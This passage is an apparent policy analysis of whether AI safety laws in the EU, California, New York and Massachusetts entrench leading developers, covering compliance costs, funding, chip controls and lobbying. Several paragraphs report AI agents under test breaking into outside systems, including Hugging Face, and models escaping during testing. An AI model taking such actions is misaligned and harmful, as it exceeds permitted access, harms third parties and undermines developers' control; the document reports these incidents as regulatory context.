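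The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) linked the requests to that summer's hacking incidents, in which AI agents under test broke into outside systems. But the questions sent to more than 30 companies were about copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, such as how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model.

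The AI Office was less likely to send a formal letter to companies it already knew. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every developer because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. This is a small version of the advantage that older companies have in Carpenter's model of drug approval.

The disadvantage for the others seems minor, though. Two lawyers each spending a month on the answers at $250 an hour would cost about $80,000. Some recipients were also questioned because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

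Leading developers can also compete for the regulator's goodwill by offering access to their models, and a newcomer with a less capable model has nothing comparable to offer. In *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, LaCasse reports that OpenAI was offering the Commission access to its latest model in May 2026, while the EU was pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from both companies.

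The two companies have faced scrutiny despite that closeness. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. On September 11 a Commission spokesperson warned that the EU could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that the first formal cases could open that month or in January.

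The AI Act's first big penalties may therefore fall on incumbents. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, hundreds of times the estimated cost of the paperwork and testing. But the Commission might not be able to impose a fine for these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape while a developer is still testing them.

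A case against an incumbent could still burden newcomers. Before ordering a developer to act, the Commission normally holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. These would bind only OpenAI or Anthropic. But if the AI Office came to expect the same measures from everyone, other developers would have to match precautions designed for companies running thousands of agents at once.

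### Has California enforced SB 53?

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework written for the law. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI had already published safety policies they could adapt.

The first prominent allegation of a violation came in February 2026, when The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group said the company had released it without safeguards its own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act independently for long periods, and said it was confident it had complied. The dispute shows that publishing a detailed framework can create legal risk for a company, a risk smaller developers avoid because they don't have to publish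 one.

California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over a different matter, the Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026. The lawsuit, which again targets an incumbent, alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable.

No small developer appears to have come under SB 53 or to have left California because of it. This isn't surprising, because the law's $1 million penalty applies only to large developers. Leaving would also be a poor way to avoid the law, since a developer in Texas would presumably still want Californian customers.

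### Are developers staying below the thresholds?

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

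SB 53 uses the same figure, 10^26, but it counts later training as well as the original run. A developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would pass the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, although neither stage would pass it alone. Some of those Claude models could therefore still be frontier models under the law if Kaplan's figures cover only the original runs, but most are outside it if the figures cover all the training.

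Anthropic itself could still be covered, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, one model above the threshold. It would then need a framework and a whistleblower channel. But the framework has to cover only its frontier models, and the company would not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, so the law may be adding less to its costs than a reader would guess from the number of documents it publishes.

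If Anthropic can build a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations, a new rival that learned to train as efficiently could match it without having any obligations under SB 53. That rival would have no compliance costs, so the law couldn't entrench Anthropic by keeping the rival out. New York's law will have the same gap when it takes effect in January, because it uses the same threshold.

The threshold could work against entrants. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold. If that is right, California's rules cover the entrant's model but leave out many of the incumbent's. A newcomer that uses more computing power to make up for less efficient methods is more likely to be covered than a leader with better methods.

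Anthropic would have had little financial reason to keep its models small to avoid the law. A large developer that already publishes safety documents would save perhaps half a million dollars a year, far less than the revenue it could lose by selling a weaker model. Kaplan explained the models' size by saying that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, but didn't say how far below the threshold the models were. The distance matters because a cluster just under 10^26 would be suspicious, while models at a third of that level would not be.

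Mistral's behavior is some evidence that developers aren't limiting training to stay below the European threshold, which is ten times lower. If Mistral Large 4 took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations over two months, it crossed that threshold after about 33 days, and Mistral kept training it.

Outsiders can't rule out that other developers deliberately kept training runs below the Act's compute threshold. Uuk cites an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Until it can, outsiders would struggle to distinguish a developer that ended a run at 9 × 10^24 operations to avoid those duties from one that ran out of money.

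## How much of the barrier to entry comes from compute, capital and talent?

A newcomer would need roughly $1.25 billion over two years, at 2025 prices, to get within about a year of the leading models. Nearly two-thirds would go on computing and about a quarter on staff. Safety rules in Europe, California and New York would add between 0.2 and 2 percent to that cost.

### A newcomer's budget

The best evidence on what challengers spend comes from Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, including $183 million on computing for research and training, $72 million on staff and $9 million on computing for customers. Two years at that rate would cost about $1.25 billion. The budget below divides a similar sum among a newcomer's expenses. The split is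 an assumption, though the figures for computing and staff are close to Z.ai's.

| Item | Assumption | Cost over two years, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers for final training runs | Rented; two runs at $60 million each | 120 | 10% |
| Chips and data centers for research and failed runs | Rented | 630 | 50% |
| Chips and data centers for serving customers | Rented; few customers at first | 50 | 4% |
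| Staff | 200 people at $750,000 a year, including shares | 300 | 24% |
| Data | Licenses and examples written by experts | 50 | 4% |
| Distribution | Sales and marketing | 100 | 8% |
| **Total before compliance** | | **1,250** | **100%** |
| Compliance, low | European duties only | 2 | 0.2% |
| Compliance, high | European duties at ten times the estimate, plus California and New York | 24 | 1.9% |

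People who quote the cost of a frontier model often mean only the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of these runs for released models with their developers' total spending on R&D compute. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

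At $2 per chip-hour, with Nvidia H100 chips running at a quarter of their peak speed, a $60 million run would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European threshold but well below the American one. In the low case, the newcomer therefore pays only for European compliance, which The Future Society estimates at about $1.1 million a model. In the high case, European compliance would cost ten times that estimate, and cheaper chips would push the models over the American threshold as well. The newcomer would also have a rich parent company, so it would have to meet a large developer's duties in California and New York, at about $1.4 million a year.

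In the earlier example of 20 companies considering entry, a cost of $24 million would have about a one-in-four chance of deterring at least one. A 10 percent rise in the price of computing would cost this newcomer $80 million and would deter more than three times as many companies on average.

The data and distribution rows are the least certain. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google was paying Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, more than this newcomer can spend on data in two years. OpenAI spent $5.7 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, over four times the newcomer's whole budget, according to the audited accounts described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). A newcomer that releases its model's weights can save on distribution because other companies will host the model, but it will earn less from the model.

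The newcomer's two-year budget would be enough to get near the frontier but not to lead it. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend the newcomer's entire budget in about 12 days.

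Training costs are also still rising. An earlier Epoch AI study of 45 frontier models found that the cost of a final run was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. Growth may have slowed since. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive run as of July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, or about a doubling each year. If the duties stay the same, compliance will make up a shrinking share of the budget of any company trying to keep up with the leaders.

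### Who can raise the money?

The companies that own the data centers spend far more. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

A newcomer doesn't have to match these sums. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and cloud companies rent much of what they build to anyone who can pay. The cloud companies' spending therefore makes it easier for a newcomer to start, but harder for it to overtake the leaders. Of the five developers that Epoch AI ranked highest in computing power in late 2025, only xAI was an entrant, and it probably ranked fifth.

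The funding gap is similar. The next table compares recent funding rounds. OpenAI's figures come from *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic's from *Anthropic* (Sacra), Mistral's from *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* (Mistral AI), and Moonshot's from China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

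| Developer | Round | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| Mistral | September 2026 | €3 billion | Over €21 billion |
| Moonshot | May 2026 | Over $2 billion | $50 billion in a later round |

OpenAI raised more than 30 times as much as Mistral. Yet either entrant's round would cover the newcomer's entire budget, so some startups can clearly raise enough to get near the frontier. Staying there is harder. OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it took in, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. At the prices in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026),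 its planned stock market listing would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion.

Researchers' pay can rival the cost of a training run. In June 2025, Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and The New York Times later reported that Meta had hired a 24-year-old researcher for about $250 million over four years. One hire on the latter terms would add 10 percent to the newcomer's two-year budget, about five times the high estimate for compliance. However, these are extreme cases, and the bonus figure is Altman's claim about a competitor. MiniMax spent only $48 million on its entire staff in the first nine months of 2025.

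### Would the frontier be concentrated without any rules?

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. Training is a large fixed cost and answering one more query is cheap, so the average cost per query falls as a developer gains customers. If training costs $1 billion and each query costs 1 cent to answer, a developer with 100 billion queries pays an average of 2 cents per query, while one with 10 billion pays 11 cents.

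A developer can adapt one model to many uses instead of training a separate one for each. The first companies in the market already have chips, data and experienced researchers, so a latecomer may have to pay more for all three and work out for itself what the leaders have stopped publishing. Vipra and Korinek expected a few leaders at the frontier and intense competition among less advanced models.

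Much of this has held up. The four incumbents still had 86 percent of business use in mid-2025, and costs have fallen relative to revenue as scale has increased. According to Sacra's figures, Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold between the first nine months of 2025 and the same period in 2026, while its spending on computing fell from $1.72 to $0.57 per dollar of revenue.

The natural monopoly argument looks weaker. No company has pulled away, and at least seven developers have reached the frontier since mid-2023. One reason may be that serving customers isn't so cheap. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion serving customers in 2025, or 60 cents of every dollar of revenue. Twice as many customers would have halved its training cost per customer but barely changed the share of revenue spent on serving them, so a smaller rival was at less of a disadvantage than in the example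 above.

Vipra and Korinek also expected private data to favor large technology companies, which hold most of what people produce online. DeepSeek and Moonshot reached the frontier without comparable data, so either private data has mattered less than the paper suggested or the two companies found a substitute for it.

The paper treats regulation as an addition to these barriers. It warns that compliance involves large fixed costs and can entrench monopolies, but it still recommends safety and quality standards, partly because customers in a concentrated market can't easily punish a bad product by switching to a competitor. If its economics are even roughly right, the frontier would probably have only a few leaders even without safety rules, so concentration alone is very weak evidence that the rules have entrenched anyone.

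### Ways round the barriers

Companies that follow the leader can spend less because they know which ideas worked and can skip many of the experiments that took up 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing. If this were their only advantage, they should devote a much larger share of their computing to final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent without its video models. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Both companies did spend far less in total, $141 million and $216 million in a year compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. Better algorithms also help, as when Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with apparently far less compute.

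A company can also start from someone else's open weights and avoid most of the costs in the first two rows of the budget. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, according to Sacra. Companies can enter the market for AI products this way, but none has yet become a new frontier developer by doing so.

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the most disputed route. Vipra and Korinek cited early research showing that small models trained this way copied the larger models' answers to ordinary questions but lacked their breadth. Developers have since used distillation on a much larger scale. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the output would cost about $520,000 at the current price of Claude Opus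 5.5, or 1 percent of the newcomer's data budget.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

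Anthropic's own count fits the second view better, because MiniMax took the most from Claude but DeepSeek and Moonshot built stronger models. The count isn't conclusive, since it covers only one company's models and only the activity Anthropic detected. Distillation also needs a stronger model to copy, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, and if they learned to prevent it, they would raise a barrier to entry unrelated to safety law.

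Cloud partnerships give AI developers both chips and customers, usually from a company that sells its own models. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of OpenAI's total costs. Google has invested in Anthropic, is one of its largest suppliers of computing and competes directly with it. China Money Network reports that Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in September 2026 about hosting Kimi for a share of the revenue. An entrant with a good open model can therefore get American distribution through the incumbents and their backers.

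Governments also provide capital. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Samsung led Mistral's €3 billion round and the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it. The Commission is helping to fund a company it also regulates. Even a €50 million contribution from the fund would be about 50 times The Future Society's estimate of what the AI Act costs for one model at the threshold. In China, the state-owned China Mobile joined Moonshot's May round.

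### Export controls on chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which has the same peak speed as its H100 but slower connections between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s. The United States extended the restrictions to the H800 in October 2023 and has changed them several times since.

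These controls are a government barrier to entry, and they may protect American incumbents whatever their purpose. They aren't safety-testing rules, though, because a Chinese developer can't get an exemption by testing its models. They also seem to constrain Chinese developers more than any compliance cost does. Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. Demand for Kimi K3 strained Moonshot's computing capacity in the summer of 2026, though sudden success could strain any small company's capacity.

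The chip controls make it hard to isolate the effect of safety rules by comparing Chinese and European developers. Z.ai has scarce chips and little exposure to Western safety rules, while Mistral can buy the best chips and is subject to the full European duties. If one is a month ahead of the other, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from chips, safety duties or home markets. If the controls set Chinese developers back by three months and freedom from safety duties saved them two weeks, their lag would look like evidence that lightly regulated developers do worse.

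### Europe before and after the AI Act

Europe had few frontier developers even before the AI Act. Google bought DeepMind, then the strongest European lab, in 2014, seven years before the Commission proposed the law. In mid-2023, while legislators were still negotiating, all four incumbents were American. By February 2024 the EU had one developer near the frontier, Mistral. It probably still had only one in December 2026, 16 months after the Act's duties began to apply.

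The numbers are too small to show that the Act had no effect. Founders could have worried about it from 2021, and a second or third European developer might have appeared without it. But Britain has no such law, and none of the seven entrants is British. A lack of money is the more obvious explanation. Stanciuc calls Mistral's round the largest in European technology, but it was about a twentieth of what Anthropic had raised in May.

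### Can a small cost still deter a newcomer?

Critics can accept that compute is the biggest barrier to entry and still object to adding a regulatory one. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* does both. It says that a handful of firms increasingly control chips and data, and that well-meaning guardrails "double as moats." The argument about guardrails doesn't depend on compliance being a large part of the budget, because even a small cost can deter a company that only just expects to break even. But few companies are likely to be in that position.

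Investors may also react to legal risk, which can cost far more than the paperwork. Suppose they expect a company to be worth $1.35 billion after they invest $1.25 billion. If they then come to believe there is a 10 percent chance that a regulator will keep its model off the market and leave them with nothing, the expected value falls to $1.215 billion, less than their investment, so they don't invest. The expected loss of $135 million is more than 60 times the low compliance estimate. The fear may be exaggerated, since the Commission has yet to order a recall and the American state laws require no approval before release, but it would still keep the company out.

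Nobody knows how often this happens, because startups that fail to raise money rarely leave a public record of why. Mistral's investors were not deterred, and committed €3 billion about five weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine the company. But Mistral was an established business and the Commission's own fund was investing alongside them, advantages that a founder seeking a first $100 million doesn't have.

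## Did the leading developers support the rules said to protect them?

Three of the four leading developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta, resisted the stricter rules proposed since 2023, though some of them later accepted milder ones. The fourth, Anthropic, backed California's SB 53 and a tougher proposal in Massachusetts, but in October 2026 it was also circulating a draft federal bill that safety advocates considered far too weak.

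The table lists each position and where it appeared. Trade groups are in italics. Their positions are weaker evidence because a group may not speak for every member.

| Rule | Who | Position | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta | Against | Private lobbying that later became public |
| | Mistral, Aleph Alpha | Against | Lobbying of the French and German governments |
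| California SB 1047 | OpenAI | Against | Letter to Senator Wiener, August 2024 |
| | Google | "Oppose unless amended" | Position registered on the bill |
| | Meta | "Concerns" | Position registered on the bill |
| | Anthropic | "Support if amended", then cautiously favorable | Letters of July and August 2024 |
| | xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, was in favor | Public post, August 2024 |
| | *Trade groups representing large developers* | *Against* | *Letters on the bill* |
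| California SB 53 | Anthropic | In favor | Public endorsement, September 2025 |
| | OpenAI | Against | Letter to Governor Newsom, August 2025 |
| | Meta | Mildly favorable | Statement after the legislature passed it |
| New York RAISE Act, original version | Anthropic | Critical | Public post by its policy chief, June 2025 |
| | *CCIA (Amazon, Google, Meta); AI Alliance (Meta); Tech:NYC (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft)* | *Against* | *Statements on the bill* |
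| Federal preemption, 2025 | OpenAI, Meta | In favor | Policy statements |
| | Google | In favor, with a light federal framework | Policy statement |
| | Anthropic | Against | Newspaper article by its chief executive |
| | *CCIA, TechNet, INCOMPAS* | *In favor* | *Policy statements* |
| Massachusetts proposal, 2026 | Anthropic | In favor | Public statement |
| | OpenAI | Against | Interview with its head of state policy |
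| | Google | At odds with Anthropic | Press report only |
| Draft federal bill, 2026 | Anthropic | Wrote it | Spokesperson's statement, October 2026 |

### The fight over SB 1047

No incumbent asked for SB 1047. Senator Wiener introduced it in February 2024 with three outside sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted a public computing cluster. Their closest tie to a frontier developer was through Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety and also advised xAI, an entrant rather than an incumbent. Hendrycks gave up about $20 million of equity in another AI company after opponents called the stake a conflict of interest.

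Many of the bill's opponents called it a gift to the big AI companies, but three of the four companies it was said to favor didn't want it. OpenAI told Wiener that the bill could slow progress and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should set such rules. Google opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and Meta registered concerns. a16z and the startup investor Y Combinator led the public campaign against the bill, and prominent investors such as Ron Conway and Reid Hoffman also opposed it. Some of the investors had ties to the companies the bill would supposedly have protected. Andreessen sat on Meta's board, and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's.

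Elon Musk, who founded the entrant xAI, said SB 1047 was a tough call but that California should probably pass it, while most incumbents resisted it. The strong version of the entrenchment claim predicts the opposite. However, Musk is not representative of founders in general, because xAI could easily afford to comply.

Anthropic's position changed as legislators amended the bill. In July 2024 the company offered to support the bill if it were changed, mainly to punish developers for harm that had occurred instead of policing their safety plans in advance. After legislators adopted several of its suggestions in August, Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this."

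Observers still disagree about whether Anthropic supported the bill. Some count it as a backer, while others call it neutral because a company that considers a law only slightly better than nothing may prefer to wait for a better one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his own account in a post on December 7, 2026, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He wrote that he had thought a veto almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. He sketched several alternative structures for the bill himself, discussed them with Wiener's team and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. He later called the governor to restate Anthropic's position. This suggests that the cautious wording was deliberate, but Amodei was writing two years later, in reply to a critic who had said that Anthropic's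 actions didn't match its words.

By this account, the head of an incumbent helped design a frontier safety bill, which is what critics of regulatory capture worry about. But the changes are hard to describe as a barrier to entry, because they reduced the bill's requirements for every covered developer, including newcomers.

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when he thought smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Investors had complained that the bill would burden small developers. A law that met Newsom's objection would have covered more of those developers, making it more likely to entrench the incumbents.

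### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

In Europe, incumbents and entrants both lobbied against binding duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta did so mostly in private. For example, OpenAI argued in a 2022 paper for EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Anthropic does not appear to have joined them.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied their own governments against binding duties. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the EU AI Act, France and Germany, joined by Italy, proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final law still included binding duties.

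Mistral's opposition makes sense if the duties threatened newcomers. OpenAI's opposition is harder to reconcile with the strong version of the claim. If the duties protected OpenAI from Mistral, OpenAI either didn't see this or didn't think the protection was worth the burden. By the summer of 2025, however, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral had all signed the Code of Practice. The law already existed and they were choosing how to comply with it, so their signatures don't show that they had come to support it.

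### SB 53, the RAISE Act and preemption

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the legislature passed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had already signed up to federal testing or Europe's Code. Meta waited until the bill had passed, then called it a step in the right direction while noting "areas for improvement."

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 grew weaker after the tech industry lobbied. But dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold both reduced the cost for a growing startup, so any lobbying that contributed to these changes made the bill less likely to entrench anyone.

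In New York, the large developers opposed the original RAISE Act mostly through trade groups. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, criticized it publicly, warning that multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical breaches could endanger smaller companies. A company that wanted such fines to keep small rivals out would be unlikely to make that complaint, although Clark may also have found it a convenient argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the version Governor Hochul agreed to in December 2025, which was much closer to SB 53.

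Preemption is a more direct test of the strong version. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta supported a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, while Amodei argued against it. A company that thought state safety laws protected it from rivals should have wanted to keep them. The three companies may have been thinking mainly of state rules on the many other subjects the moratorium would have covered, such as chatbots and automated decisions. Even so, they were willing to give up whatever protection the safety laws offered.

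### The split over Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed what would be the strictest state rule so far. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it would require independent reviews of the catastrophic risks from leading developers' models at least every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to stop a company from developing AI. Illinois requires only a yearly audit, mainly to check whether a developer follows its own guidelines, while outside evaluators in Massachusetts would judge the model's dangers for themselves.

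Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." OpenAI warned that the proposal's reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also disagreed with Anthropic.

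The rule would apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and carry fines of up to $3 million, according to 中财网's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a brief Chinese report. If each review cost $720,000, the figure used earlier for outside experts under Europe's Code, three a year would cost about $2.2 million, or 0.4 percent of revenue for a developer just above the threshold and a smaller share for a larger one. Delay could cost more, as OpenAI's objection implies.

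This is the best case for the idea that an incumbent wants to raise its rivals' costs. In September 2026, weeks after endorsing the proposal, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access to its work much like an employee's. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has since begun working with them. A legal duty to let evaluators in would therefore add less to Anthropic's costs than to those of a company with no such arrangement. But the revenue test would exempt most startups, and OpenAI, Google and Meta would be the rivals that pay the most. A rule that handicaps three incumbents and benefits a fourth could distort competition, but it wouldn't protect the leaders of 2023 from newcomers.

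Beale (2026) reported in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* that the company's employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees while lawmakers were considering the rules. The donations came from individuals, so they are weak evidence of the company's strategy.

The proposal may still fail. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that it is one section of a large economic development bill. The House passed that bill 148 to 2 without frontier AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a common text since July 30. The bill will fail if they don't finish by January 5, 2027.

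### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Congress already had a frontier safety bill when Anthropic began circulating its own. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require outside evaluation of frontier models and override the California, New York and Illinois laws. Before it was introduced, some Democrats and advocacy groups said it would fail to rein in AI companies, according to WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026).

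Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16. The draft would let the government block a model, which looks like the licensing that critics attacked in 2023, but Anthropic limited this power. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model. The danger used to justify blocking a model would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

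Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and would never let the Commerce Department set any. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim considers its provisions on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

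Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." That would be bad for safety but good for a startup that needed an audit. Strict licensing could leave only a few approved auditors, who could charge more and make newcomers wait. The features that made the draft too weak for safety advocates would therefore also make it easier for newcomers to comply, which counts against the entrenchment claim.

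Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended most of the company's draft bill in a response quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put Anthropic's published policy framework into legislative language and was shared with a few congressional offices that had wanted to see such a version. He said courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model could be abused, and that export controls and national security powers would remain. But he promised to revise the preemption wording to leave states a larger role. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to halt a model first and argue in court afterwards.

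Anthropic's later account of the draft differs in tone from its first. In October a spokesperson said, "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In his December post, Amodei said the text was not a real attempt to pass a bill and that he had never read it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he thought the team had exceeded its task by producing a complete document and had written the preemption language too broadly. He took responsibility for these mistakes but said Anthropic's position on regulation hadn't changed. The two accounts are consistent if Anthropic stands by the framework and regrets the text. But its staff did show the text to legislators, and the bill would have had the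 same effect whether or not Amodei had read it.

Amodei's post drew nearly 1.9 million views and many angry replies asking why the head of a private company was designing American law. He also dismissed the charge of regulatory capture (which 华尔街见闻 renders as "regulatory arbitrage"). Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, answered with six steps:

1. Chief executives write the laws that will regulate them.
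2. They set up political committees to fund politicians.
3. Those politicians pass the laws.
4. Regulators receive broad discretion.
5. The industry shapes how they use it.
6. Consumers suffer.

Massie said AI was at about step three of his list. The first two steps have some basis, since Amodei says he drafted parts of bills and Anthropic has paid for political campaigns. The fourth step doesn't fit the leaked draft, which would have given the Commerce Department very little discretion. The list also describes regulatory capture more than entrenchment, and none of its steps mentions newcomers.

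### Rival money in New York

Developers and their executives have also backed opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025, announced more than $100 million from backers that included a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's policy work, was also involved. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into each of two committees of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Amodei later said Anthropic's political spending was meant to counter the coalition against regulation.

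The two sides opposed each other in New York's June 2026 Democratic primary, where Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, was running for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future had named him its first target the previous November, and a committee tied to Public First Action spent money to support him.

Both a16z, which says safety rules protect the leading developers, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, were paying for a campaign against the author of a safety law. Brockman gave as an individual, and OpenAI may have had other views, but his donation is still some evidence against the strong version of the claim, at least for OpenAI. The claim fits Anthropic better, because Anthropic spent its own money to help people who write such laws.

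### What can these positions show?

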